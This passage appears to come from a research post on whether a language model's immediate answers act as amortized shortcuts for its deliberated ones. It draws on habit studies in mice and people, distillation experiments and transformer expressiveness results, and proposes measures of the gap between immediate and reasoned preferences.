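Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used the same logic in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After similar initial training, one group practised for two days on a schedule that made rewards available at unpredictable intervals, and the other practised for seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been working for. Before another, it had free access to the other flavour. Comparing the two tests let the researchers separate loss of interest in a particular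 drink from simply being full.

Each test lasted ten minutes and offered no rewards. The mice with two days of practice pressed the lever less when they had just filled up on the flavour they used to earn, while those with seven days pressed about as much whether or not they had filled up on it. The researchers also delivered a drink automatically every 20 seconds and restarted the clock whenever a mouse pressed the lever. The mice with more practice pressed more and got fewer drinks as a result.

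Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region associated with habits, in mice modified to respond to the drug. Heavily trained mice became sensitive to the flavour again without retraining, so they presumably still had the information they needed to act on the drink's current worth. The result closely resembles the café example, in which an outdated value drives the choice until something removes its influence.

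Daw and colleagues explain why an animal would benefit from having both systems. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the pellets immediately changes the value of every action that leads to them. But each step of the search adds error. Looking up a stored value avoids this error, although the value takes more experience to become accurate. In their model, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. At first this is the estimate from planning, but after long training on a simple task it is the stored value.

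The model also accounts for some exceptions. Even after long training, rats remain sensitive to devaluation when two different actions earn two different foods, which gives them less experience with each. They also seem to remain sensitive when the action is entering the magazine, which is only one step from the food, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Daw and colleagues say both systems pursue "identical rational ends", in contrast to the idea in economics that an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. They add that the two systems probably interact. A search can stop partway and use stored values for everything beyond that point, so a planned choice may contain some of the cache's errors. The woman might think carefully about the noise at the café and still rely on an old value for the park.

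### Stored values and stored responses in people

An animal that keeps pressing the lever has ignored the outcome's current worth, but it might have stored only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, rather than a number. Researchers disagree about this. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the account in which habits are learned values attached to actions. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that this kind of learning depends entirely on reward, while habits are independent of their outcomes. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* found evidence that people both use stored action values and plan with ready-made action sequences, and suggests that "habit" covers several strategies. The disagreement affects which inconsistencies to expect, because each stored response is a separate choice, and together they could form a cycle of preferences.

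Showing that training creates habits has been much harder in people. The best-known positive result is from Tricomi and colleagues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes their method and reports an attempt to replicate the result. Participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, and then ate one of the snacks until they were full of it. In the original study, those who trained for three days kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on. Three later studies, including the 2018 one, failed to find this effect of training.

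Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried again with 107 students and replaced the snacks with money. They devalued one outcome by making it cost the student money. Extra training still made no difference. They argue that many apparent habits in the earlier studies were ordinary choices by people who still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. In their reanalysis of data from two of those studies, apparent habits depended on how well the devaluation had worked. An observer who misjudges what an outcome is now worth to someone can easily mistake a sensible choice for one based on an outdated value.

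Habits might also be present but hidden, because people usually have time to override them. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days to give one of two responses to each of four pictures of buildings. In the test, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. For one group of 28 people, the correct response to two of the buildings changed. These people often gave the old response when they had the least time to prepare, and the rate of old responses was 28 percentage points lower when they had the most time.

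The other group, of 29 people, learned that one of the rewards had lost its value and that they should stop responding to the buildings that led to it. Even with more time, they responded to those buildings slightly more often, partly because two people seem to have done the opposite of what they were told. People also tended to respond less overall when rushed. After adjusting for this, Rafei and colleagues found that extra time did help, but much less than in the first group. In this experiment, time pressure exposed outdated responses more clearly than outdated values.

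### Caring about more than the final outcome

In the number game, only the final number matters, but many agents also care about what happens along the way. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. Bob might therefore turn down a chance to profit by lying. An observer who tried to explain his choices by his final bank balance alone would find them incoherent, although Bob had made no mistake.

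The same could be true of the café. The woman's stored value of 8 exceeds the 3 she would get from an hour there, but she might be loyal to the owner and value going there at 5 in itself. It is always possible to explain a failure of the Bellman condition in this way. A reply in the discussion under the post shows how to construct payoffs along the way that would make any table of values correct. In a simple version, the payoff for having number $n$ after $t$ turns is

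$$r(n,t) = V(n,t) - \max_a V(a(n),\, t+1)$$

The condition fails by exactly this amount. If the player receives these payoffs during the game, the table is correct whatever numbers it contains. The same difference of 5 can therefore be either an error in the woman's estimate of the café or something she values about going there.

Wentworth accepts that an agent could maximize utility of this kind but finds this not very interesting, because any system, even a rock, maximizes some utility function over its whole history, namely one that scores whatever the system actually does high and everything else low. He thinks coherence is a demanding requirement only for long-range planning, where the utility concerns outcomes far in the future.

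The commenter replied that this wording suggests a false choice between pursuing a distant goal and being like a rock. The criticism seems fair, since Bob is neither, but it doesn't make every incoherent table reasonable. We can use Bob's integrity to predict what he will do in new situations, but we can't predict anything from payoffs invented separately for each entry. Likewise, if the woman is loyal to the café's owner, she should still choose the café after thinking about the noise, and she should lose interest if the owner sells it. If her 8 is just stale, thinking about the noise should be enough to make her choose the park.

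Another commenter said the test is hard to apply to language models. In the usual description of a model as an agent, each state is the whole text so far and each action adds a token. Once two texts have diverged, adding tokens can't make them identical, so the model never reaches the same state by two routes. Its choices therefore can't contradict each other, and every language model counts as coherent. A model can fail the test only if the researcher treats different texts as offering the same option, such as when two differently worded prompts both include a walk in the park. That may be reasonable, but it is an extra assumption about what the model is choosing between.

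Wentworth's argument also leaves out chance and approximation. He expects, but doesn't prove, that a system whose values are far from coherent will also be far from maximizing any utility over final outcomes. This approximate version of the result is the one that would apply to most real agents, because learned values are nearly always approximate.

### What an observer can infer

Suppose an observer knows only that the woman chooses the café when she answers at once and the walk when she thinks first. A single terminal utility and a stale cached value would explain this. So would two brain systems with different aims, one faster than the other. Or she might have no stable aims and choose based on whatever comes to mind. The inconsistency is compatible with a single underlying utility, but it isn't evidence of one.

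Explaining inconsistent choices by cache errors can also be too flexible. If an observer can assume any errors, one utility function and a faulty cache can fit any set of choices, just as a utility function over whole histories can.

The explanation is more convincing when the errors can be predicted from how the agent acquired its values. Before testing their mice, Manusky and colleagues knew which flavour each one had worked for and how much it had practised, so they could predict which mice would keep pressing for a drink after just having their fill of it. A researcher making an equally strong case about another agent would have to identify in advance which of its stored values were likely to be wrong and in which direction they would bias its immediate choices.

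## Whether a forward pass is amortized inference, and of what

To predict where an agent's shortcuts will fail, we need to know how it learned them. For the mice, this meant knowing which flavour each had worked for and how long it had practised. For a language model, it means knowing what training pushed its immediate answers towards. The shortcut proposal holds only if training pushed them towards the answers the model would give after reasoning.

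### Two kinds of optimization

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* applies the distinction between direct optimization and amortized inference to AI systems in general. A chess program that has only the rules and chooses each move by exploring possible moves and replies is a direct optimizer. An amortized optimizer learns from a large collection of problems and their solutions. An amortized chess network would have to train on millions of games, but it could then choose a move in one pass.

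A commenter on the post proposed formulas for the two. In slightly adapted form, the direct optimizer's answer to a problem $x$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{y}\, C(x,y)$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of giving answer $y$. The amortized optimizer's answer is

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(y, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

where $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, $D$ is the collection of solved problems, and $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the stored solution. Both formulas contain a search for a minimum. The direct optimizer searches over answers once it has the problem, while the amortized optimizer searches over weights during training and has finished before anyone asks it anything.

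Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves, using a network's quick guesses to decide which moves to explore and a learned estimate of each position to help judge where those moves lead.

Millidge argues that almost all of today's machine learning is amortized, including generative models such as GPT. In supervised learning, a network trains on inputs paired with the right outputs, and one forward pass then turns a new input into probabilities over outputs. This fits the second formula, which doesn't specify where the solutions in $D$ came from. If someone glanced at a photograph and labelled it "dog", the network had no costly computation to approximate. Language models are therefore amortized in the broad sense that training does the optimizing in advance. Whether they also fit the narrower definition, in which a fast computation approximates a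 slow one, depends on what they were trained on.

The source of the solutions also limits what an amortized optimizer can achieve. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, whereas an amortized one would become a perfect model of the solutions in its data. Millidge's example is asking a GPT model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI with human values. The training data contain people's guesses about such a book but not the book itself, so better training would produce better imitations of those guesses.

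### Search inside a single pass

A network that learned by amortization might still search when it answers. Millidge suggested that training could build a small search into the layers if searching were the best way to get the right outputs. He mentioned evidence that language models can solve linear regression from examples in the prompt, possibly by refining an initial guess in small steps. But he doubted that one forward pass could contain a powerful search, because searching usually requires repetition and branching, and current networks have a fixed number of layers and no loops.

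One commenter replied that this was too confident, since nobody knows what architecture a search needs. The commenter added that language models are good at imitating people who pursue goals, which suggests that something close to search happens inside a forward pass. Another commenter answered that a network could produce the same behaviour from many learned rules of thumb. This seems right, because a strong chess move doesn't tell us whether the player looked ahead.

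If a single pass does contain some search, immediate and deliberated answers differ only in degree, though the difference is large. A network with 80 layers can run at most 80 layers of computation in sequence before an immediate answer, and about 80,000 if it first generates a chain of 1,000 tokens.

### What each stage of training approximates

Developers usually begin with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human text. Some of this text records the results of deliberation. A judge may take weeks to reach a ruling, and a model that predicts the ruling directly from the facts of the case approximates that slow computation in one forward pass. But the model is approximating the judge's deliberation rather than its own, and the training data also contain snap judgements, jokes and lies. In the example of the nurse with the dying man's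 letter, pretraining pushes the immediate answer towards what people tend to write after similar stories, which may differ from what the model would conclude by reasoning.

In *reward training*, developers adjust the model so that its outputs score highly, often according to a second network that predicts human ratings. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that this closely parallels a known slow method, in which a developer leaves the model unchanged, generates 100 replies to every request, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Reward training does the computation in advance, so that a single reply scores well. A natural measure of this shortcut's error is how much lower the single reply scores than the best of the 100.

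The commenter added that the comparison is exact only if the developer leaves out the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The commenter also said it would be closer to Millidge's definition, which involves a dataset of solutions, if the developer trained the model to imitate the winning replies. Reward training and filtering can go wrong in different ways. Research on over-optimization, which means optimizing a system for a score so heavily that the score stops tracking quality, found that quality follows different curves under the two methods.

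The slow computation in this case is a search for the reply that scores best, and it needn't involve reasoning about the dilemma. If raters like people who keep promises, the search will favour A, even if the model would choose B after three paragraphs of reasoning. Developers also reward models for the answers they give after a chain of thought. That trains the chain and the answer that follows it, and affects the immediate answer only because the model uses the same weights for both answers.

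*Distillation* trains a model on the outputs of another model, or on outputs it produced itself by a slower method. For example, developers can have a model reason through many questions and then train it to give the resulting answers without the reasoning. This trains the model's immediate answers to match its deliberated ones. Pretraining and ordinary reward training do not have this target, so the shortcut proposal best fits models whose training included this kind of distillation.

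### Sampling a chain of thought from a posterior

Some researchers have applied amortized inference to language models in the full technical sense, but the thing they amortized was the chain of thought. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated the chain as a hidden cause that links a question to its answer. For a question $x$, a chain $c$ and an answer $y$, the posterior is

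$$p(c \mid x, y) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c')}$$

In the earlier medical example, the question and answer would be the symptoms and the chain would be the illness. A chain has a high posterior probability if it is a natural continuation of the question and makes the answer likely. The numerator is easy to calculate for one chain, but the denominator is a sum over every possible chain. The standard slow method proposes and revises many candidate chains for each new question. Hu and colleagues instead used a technique called a *generative flow network* to train the model to write chains with probability proportional to the numerator.

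They tested this on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. In one task, the model decided whether a sentence about a film was objective or subjective. The trained model wrote ten possible reasons, answered after each, and took the majority answer. The comparison model was trained on the same examples to give the label directly.

| Labelled examples | Trained to answer directly | Trained to write chains |
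|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 87.7% |

Reasoning helped a great deal when there were few examples, but with 50 examples direct answers were about as accurate as reasoned ones. In a second task, the model added and subtracted short lists of numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time. After training on lists of three or four numbers, it was right 95.2% of the time on new lists of three, 75.4% on lists of four and 40.7% on lists of five. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the corresponding figures were 72.1%, 19.6% and 12.8%. Accuracy probably fell on lists of five partly because they were not in the training data, although longer lists also allow more mistakes.

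*Proof Flow* (2024) uses the same technique to sample formal proofs, and describes it as moving the computation needed for sampling from the time of use to training. In both cases the trained model still writes out its reasoning. It can reach a good chain of reasoning more directly, but its immediate answers may be no better than before.

Choosing chains because they lead to a known answer is also risky, since a chain can make an answer likely just by stating it. The factor $p(c \mid x)$ in the formula above limits this risk, because the chain must also be likely given the question alone. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of training on chains that a model wrote with the answer in view. This lowered scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 16.2 points compared with training on chains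 written without the answer. Most of the drop came from chains that stated the answer early instead of deriving it.

### Training direct answers on reasoned ones

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to skip its own reasoning. They ran Llama-2-70B-chat on unlabelled questions using several slow methods, kept the answers that were consistent across repeated runs, and discarded the intermediate text. They then trained the same model to produce those answers directly. In two of the tasks, the slow method had the model rephrase the question before answering.

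| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

The shortcut did much better than the slow method on the first task partly because Yu and colleagues sampled the slow method eight times per question and trained only on majority answers, which are more reliable than single ones. Training also made the model familiar with the task. When the researchers distilled the model's own direct answers with the same filter, accuracy still rose to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the slow method.

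In another experiment, closer to a choice between valued options, the model judged which of two replies to a user was better. In the slow method, it listed criteria, scored the replies on each separately, and combined the scores. For distillation, the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the replies swapped places. On writing questions, agreement with human experts was 49.0% for the original direct judgements, 63.1% for the slow method and 70.8% for direct judgements after distillation. A model can therefore compress at least some evaluative reasoning into a short answer.

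The method failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems where the slow method was an ordinary chain of thought. One possible reason is that only about 57% of the answers it trained on were correct, but newer work suggests that the kind of problem matters too. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with a thinking switch. The teacher copy received a question together with its complete chain of thought, and the student copy, with thinking off, received only the question. Training moved the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. For a one-letter answer, it would minimize

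$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

This is close to the objective for training an inference network, except that the teacher's answer after reasoning replaces the posterior. The second task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour.

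| Qwen3-4B | Grade-school maths | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 94% | 92% |
| Thinking off, before training | 86% | 29% |
| Thinking off, after full distillation | 92% | 12% |

Student models beat the teacher on graph colouring by four or five points when they had to absorb only 30% to 70% of the reasoning chain and could write out the rest. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully absorb the reasoning for this task.

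Their own comparison suggests a narrower conclusion. After ordinary fine-tuning to go straight from question to solution, the model scored 88.7% on graphs like those in training, using only 68 tokens on average. On graphs that needed six colours instead of three or four, it scored 11.4%, while the original model with thinking on reached 45%. It scored zero on the maths problems because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. So a direct answer could nearly match deliberation on familiar graphs but failed badly on unfamiliar ones, as we would expect from a shortcut fitted to the usual cases.

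Distillation can also leave a difference between the two answers even if the student has unlimited capacity. Suppose 40% of a model's chains about the letter focus on the promise and end with a 0.999 probability of A, and the other 60% focus on the son and end with a 0.1 probability of A. The deliberated answer is then A 46% of the time. A student trained on many such chains with the formula above would average their log odds, as the flu network did, and answer A about 81% of the time. A student trained on answers sampled after the reasoning would approach 46%, and one trained on majority votes would nearly always answer B.

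The choice of which chains to keep also affects the target. Kalwar and colleagues kept only those that led to a correct answer, so their student learned from a corrected version of the teacher's deliberation. Filtering this way isn't possible for the nurse's dilemma, which has no answer key.

Developers may also distil direct answers for only some questions. One mixture tested in *NaturalThoughts* (2025) used full reasoning for training questions where disagreement suggested difficulty, and condensed answers for the rest. A model trained this way would learn to answer the easier questions immediately, but might answer the harder ones poorly without reasoning first.

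### Agreement without distillation

Immediate answers often match deliberated ones even when the model hasn't been trained to make them match. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to its eventual answer on four-option medical questions before it wrote any reasoning. The average was 0.75. It fell to 0.64 after the model trained on a teacher's chains of thought, so distilling the reasoning itself moved the immediate answers further from the deliberated ones.

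The high starting figure fits the shortcut proposal, but a simpler explanation is that medical questions have correct answers, which a model that has learned medicine will often give with or without reasoning. Agreement on moral choices is harder to explain this way, although both modes could be reproducing the same common opinion from the training data.

Some writers use "amortized inference" more loosely, for any computation done during training so that it needn't be done at the time of use. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI calls short correct answers "cached cognition". It used concise, correct examples to train models that answer questions about images. Its largest model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and 69.1% accuracy, compared with 1,284 tokens and 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length. DatologyAI acknowledges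 in a footnote that the formal meaning of amortized inference doesn't strictly apply to its work.

Its results are also a reason not to take "cached" too literally. Each model got some questions right that the other got wrong, and DatologyAI concludes that its training does more than compress reasoning into fewer tokens. If the short answers were imperfect copies of the long ones, we would expect them to be wrong on most of the questions the long ones got wrong, plus some others. This evidence is limited because the two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so neither was a shortcut for the other.

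### Why a shortcut must sometimes fail

Suppose someone puts five labelled cups in a row, gives you a long list of rearrangements, and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to carry them out one at a time. Each move is easy, but its effect depends on where the earlier ones left the cups. A model can follow this method in a chain of thought by writing down the order after every move. In a single forward pass, it has to compute the final order in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

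Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that this limits what a single pass can do. Their theorem concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, and makes these assumptions:

- the number of layers stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows
- the network rounds every number to a fixed count of bits
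- the lists of numbers that represent each token grow no faster than some power of $n$

Without a chain of thought, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$. Tracking the five cups through an arbitrarily long list is not in this class. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, even if the size of each token's representation grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

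Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks of this kind. Three of the tasks, including combining rearrangements, seem to require sequential work. On these, networks without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed, while networks with one needed only a small number of layers to succeed. The control task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock and which a network can do in parallel.

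The limit is weaker if the network's numbers can become more precise as the input gets longer. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results then place single-pass transformers in a somewhat larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits can also take majority votes. Most experts believe the cup problem is outside TC⁰ too, but nobody has proved it.

Longer chains allow more computation. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds a lot. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates their main bounds for $r$ written steps:

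$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2)$$

With $r$ steps of reasoning, a transformer can solve every problem that an idealized computer can solve in about $r$ steps. The computer needs at most about $r^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to solve any problem a transformer can solve this way.

These results show that no fixed network can have a perfect shortcut for every problem, but they don't show that the immediate answer to the nurse's dilemma is wrong. They concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a large enough network could in principle store every answer for inputs up to any fixed length. The results also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a model may not learn to use its written steps effectively.

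It is also unclear whether moral choices need many steps in sequence. A model weighing the promise, the father's wishes and the harm to the son might assess all three at once and add them up, which is closer to modular addition than to tracking cups. Asking what the father would have wanted had he foreseen his son's reaction puts one judgement inside another, but this adds only a step or two, and large networks have dozens of layers. A failure on such a question is more likely to come from what the network learned than from a lack of depth.

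### What models manage without written reasoning

Experiments can show where current models need to write out their reasoning, provided they prevent the models from doing so. Turning thinking off often doesn't prevent it. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 17,556 tokens per response with thinking on and still wrote 3,719 with it off. Qwen3-4B's 86% score on grade-school maths without thinking has the same problem, since those answers averaged about 260 tokens, enough to work through a simple calculation.

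The 68-token graph colourings are a better test, because naming a colour for every point leaves little room for anything else. They still aren't single-pass answers, since the model conditions each colour on those it has already assigned. But the model did well on familiar graphs and badly on harder ones, with hardly any written working in either case.

Training can also change which questions need written reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on trick problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. An earlier GPT-3 model did better when prompted to reason, whereas ChatGPT models could solve the problems without a chain of thought. All these models were transformers with a fixed number of layers, so the depth limit alone can't explain why the GPT-3 model needed the extra text.

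### Deliberation as a series of guesses

*State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a language model produces its reasoning tokens in the same way as its final answer. This complicates the shortcut proposal, which has so far treated the deliberated answer as the product of a slower and better computation. If each forward pass is an amortized guess, a chain of thought is hundreds or thousands of such guesses in a row, and each one can add an error. If every step of a 100-step argument has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being error-free.

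The chain can still help. Someone who has memorized the multiplication table can use it to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper without having memorized the product. More generally, Hu and colleagues say that writing out a chain helps when the steps are easier to predict than the answer is directly from the question. The model may have learned good shortcuts for the small steps and a poor one for the whole problem. It can also go back and check its work, which the 37% figure leaves out.

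A chain helps less against an error that affects all its steps. If training has led the network to give too much weight to promises, it may do so in each paragraph about the letter, and a longer chain would repeat the mistake. Sampling many chains and taking a majority vote would reduce random errors but leave this one in place. Daw and colleagues noted the same weakness in animals, whose planning can rely on stored values that are out of date.

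Millidge describes chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization. That seems fair when the model lists several options, works out where each would lead and picks the best. A chain that supports only one option from the first line involves hardly any search. Even when the model compares options, it stops once it writes a conclusion, whether or not it has found the best answer.

Because of this, a deliberated answer can be worse than an immediate one, whereas the amortization gap in variational inference can't be negative, because it compares the network's output with the best one available. After Yu and colleagues distilled their model, its direct answers to the last-letter problems were far more accurate than those of the slow method used to train it. The researchers could tell which answers were better because each problem had a known solution. When a model answers A at once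 and B after three paragraphs about the letter, the judgement that the son's pain outweighs the promise also came from forward passes, and there is no solution to check it against.

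## What would count as an amortization gap in a preference

A researcher can measure how far a model's immediate answers are from its deliberated ones even when there is no answer key, as with the dying man's letter. Showing that this difference is an error is harder, because it requires a standard for scoring both answers.

### The distance between two sets of answers

Let $P$ be the model's immediate distribution over the options and $Q$ its deliberated one. With $x'$ again standing for the prompt that invites reasoning and $c$ for a chain of thought,

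$$P(y) = p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad Q(y) = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x')\; p_\theta(y \mid x', c)$$

$P$ and $Q$ needn't be equal, even when the prompts are the same. Averaging over every value of a hidden variable normally gives back the original probability, but here $P$ describes a letter that comes straight after the question, while $Q$ describes one that comes after a chain of thought. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction.

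The gap for a question is the distance between the two distributions. One common measure of distance is

$$G(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

which runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. With two options, $G$ is the difference between the two probabilities of A.

This measure ignores any order among the answers, which matters if the model rates something on a scale. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used a different one to track how far a cue in the prompt moved models' ratings of moral dilemmas from 1 to 7:

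$$W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{6} |F_P(i) - F_Q(i)|$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of a rating of $i$ or lower. If a model always answers 3 at once and always answers 4 after reasoning, $W_1$ is 1. If it moves from 3 to 7, $W_1$ is 4, although $G$ is 1 in both cases.

A researcher can often read $P$ directly from the probabilities the network gives its first token. *Beyond Sycophancy* did this for most of its models and used the frequencies in 20 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5. $Q$ is harder to get. Nobody can add up every possible chain, so the researcher has to sample them, and should sample many chains instead of drawing many answers from one. When *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) swapped chains in its experiments, the content of the chain accounted for about 99% of the variance in final accuracy.

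Part of $G$ may come from the difference in wording between the prompts $x$ and $x'$. One check is to give the model $x'$ and make it answer after an empty chain. If that alone moves the answer from A to B, the reasoning did not cause the change.

The amortization gap in variational inference measures a shortfall from the optimum $q^*$, whereas $G$ compares two outputs of the same model and doesn't change if they are swapped. Researchers who amortize chains of thought also have a target. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) and the work of Hu and colleagues, the target is a posterior that depends on a known answer, and the nurse's dilemma has no known answer.

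### How much disagreement is sampling noise

Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.7 when it answers at once and 0.4 when it reasons first. If a researcher draws one answer of each kind, the two answers will differ 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. Reporting that reasoning changes the model's answer 54% of the time would be misleading, because sampling alone makes two immediate answers differ 42% of the time and two deliberated answers 48%.

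We can find the part that noise can't explain by pairing 100 immediate answers with 100 deliberated ones so that as many pairs as possible match. The immediate answers include 70 As and the deliberated ones include 40, so 40 pairs can match on A and 30 on B. The remaining 30 pairs must each combine an immediate A with a deliberated B, and this unavoidable 30% is $G$.

The raw disagreement rate is a poor guide to the gap. With two options, its excess over the average of the two within-mode rates is the square of the gap:

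$$0.54 - \frac{0.42 + 0.48}{2} = 0.09 = 0.3^2$$

A 30-point gap therefore adds only nine points to the disagreement that a researcher would see anyway.

Researchers often report a *flip rate* instead, the share of questions on which the majority answer changes between modes. The example counts as a flip because the majority moves from A to B. A model that goes from 0.95 to 0.55 has a larger gap, 0.40, but no flip. Going from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip with almost no gap, so a test set full of questions on which the model is almost evenly split can produce a high flip rate from very small shifts.

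Small samples also create false gaps. With 20 answers in each mode, the standard error of the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.15, so the gap of 0.3 is only two standard errors from zero. Because $G$ can't be negative, estimation errors don't cancel out across questions. A model that picks A half the time in both modes has no gap, but 20 answers in each mode would show an average gap of about 0.125. A researcher can estimate this false gap by splitting the immediate answers into two halves and measuring the distance between them.

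### Whose utility does the scoring

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 398 at once and 408 after working it out. Anyone with a calculator can see that the first answer is wrong. For the letter, the equivalent of the calculator would be the model's own utility function $u$, which gives each option a number according to how much the model values it. The benefit of deliberating would then be

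$$\sum_y Q(y)\,u(y) - \sum_y P(y)\,u(y) = 0.3\,\big(u(B) - u(A)\big)$$

An experiment can supply the 0.3. If $u(B)$ is higher, the immediate answers were worse and the gap is the shortcut's error. If $u(A)$ is higher, reasoning has made the model's choices worse. But the researcher asked the question to find out which is higher, and she can't estimate $u$ from either set of answers without assuming the result. If she uses the deliberated answers, B comes out ahead and the immediate answers look like mistakes, and if she uses the immediate answers, the opposite happens.

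More observations of the same kind would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, when nobody knows how rational an agent is, its behaviour can't be uniquely split into a set of values and a method of pursuing them. An agent that maximizes $u$ behaves exactly like one that minimizes $-u$. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because it can't separate the true split from others that would serve the agent very badly. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone can't provide.

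One assumption is that answers given after more reasoning are better. This is easy to defend for arithmetic, where people can check the results, but that doesn't mean it holds for promises.

The reasoning is not circular in every case, though. Suppose the model prefers in both modes that the son be spared pain, and its immediate answer is A only because the forward pass failed to connect the letter with the harm. The immediate answer is then a mistake by a standard that both modes share. A researcher can sometimes find such a standard by asking the model about outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them.

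Where the modes share no such standard, we can still check whether the answers are coherent. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment that does this with 25,920 calls to four models. In its example, a business can call a customer with an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job or one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first, but when asked in a separate session what each lead should sell for, it puts a higher price on the second. (The post calls the two leads equal in expected value, but on its figures they are worth $240 and $280. The model's answers are inconsistent either way.) The experiment ran each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, with ten samples. It also included eight *dominance checks*, in which one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, so a model that picks the worse one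 has probably misread the question.

If a model's prices and choices conflicted when it answered at once but agreed when it reasoned first, that would be some reason to trust the reasoned answers more. It would not be decisive, because two coherent sets of answers can reflect opposite preferences, as with the two players in the number game. Consistent answers can also be faulty. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for social bias using 54 variants of the prompt. When models compared two options directly, a chain of thought strengthened their preferences and made their answers vary less across wordings. The paper calls this concerning because the models became more confident in biased responses. A coherence test that rewarded stability across wordings would have scored the change as an improvement.

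### Rational value risk

The closest existing measure comes from Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*. They argue that a model with good values can still fail to act on them, and they call the resulting loss *rational value risk*. For each of $M$ prompts the model writes $K$ answers, and a judge gives each one a score $\hat u$. The estimated risk is the best score minus the average score:

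$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\max_{1\le k\le K}\hat u(x_i, y_{i,k}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u(x_i, y_{i,k})\right]$$

Each model wrote 32 replies to each request in UltraFeedback, a collection of user requests. In one condition the model judged its own replies, and in another a separate, larger model usually did. The judge compared every reply several times with a reference reply from the dataset. A reply scored 1 if it did at least as well as the reference on average, counting a tie as half a win, and 0 otherwise.

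| Model | Best of 32, self-judged | Average, self-judged | Risk, self-judged | Risk, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.525 | 0.470 | 0.492 |
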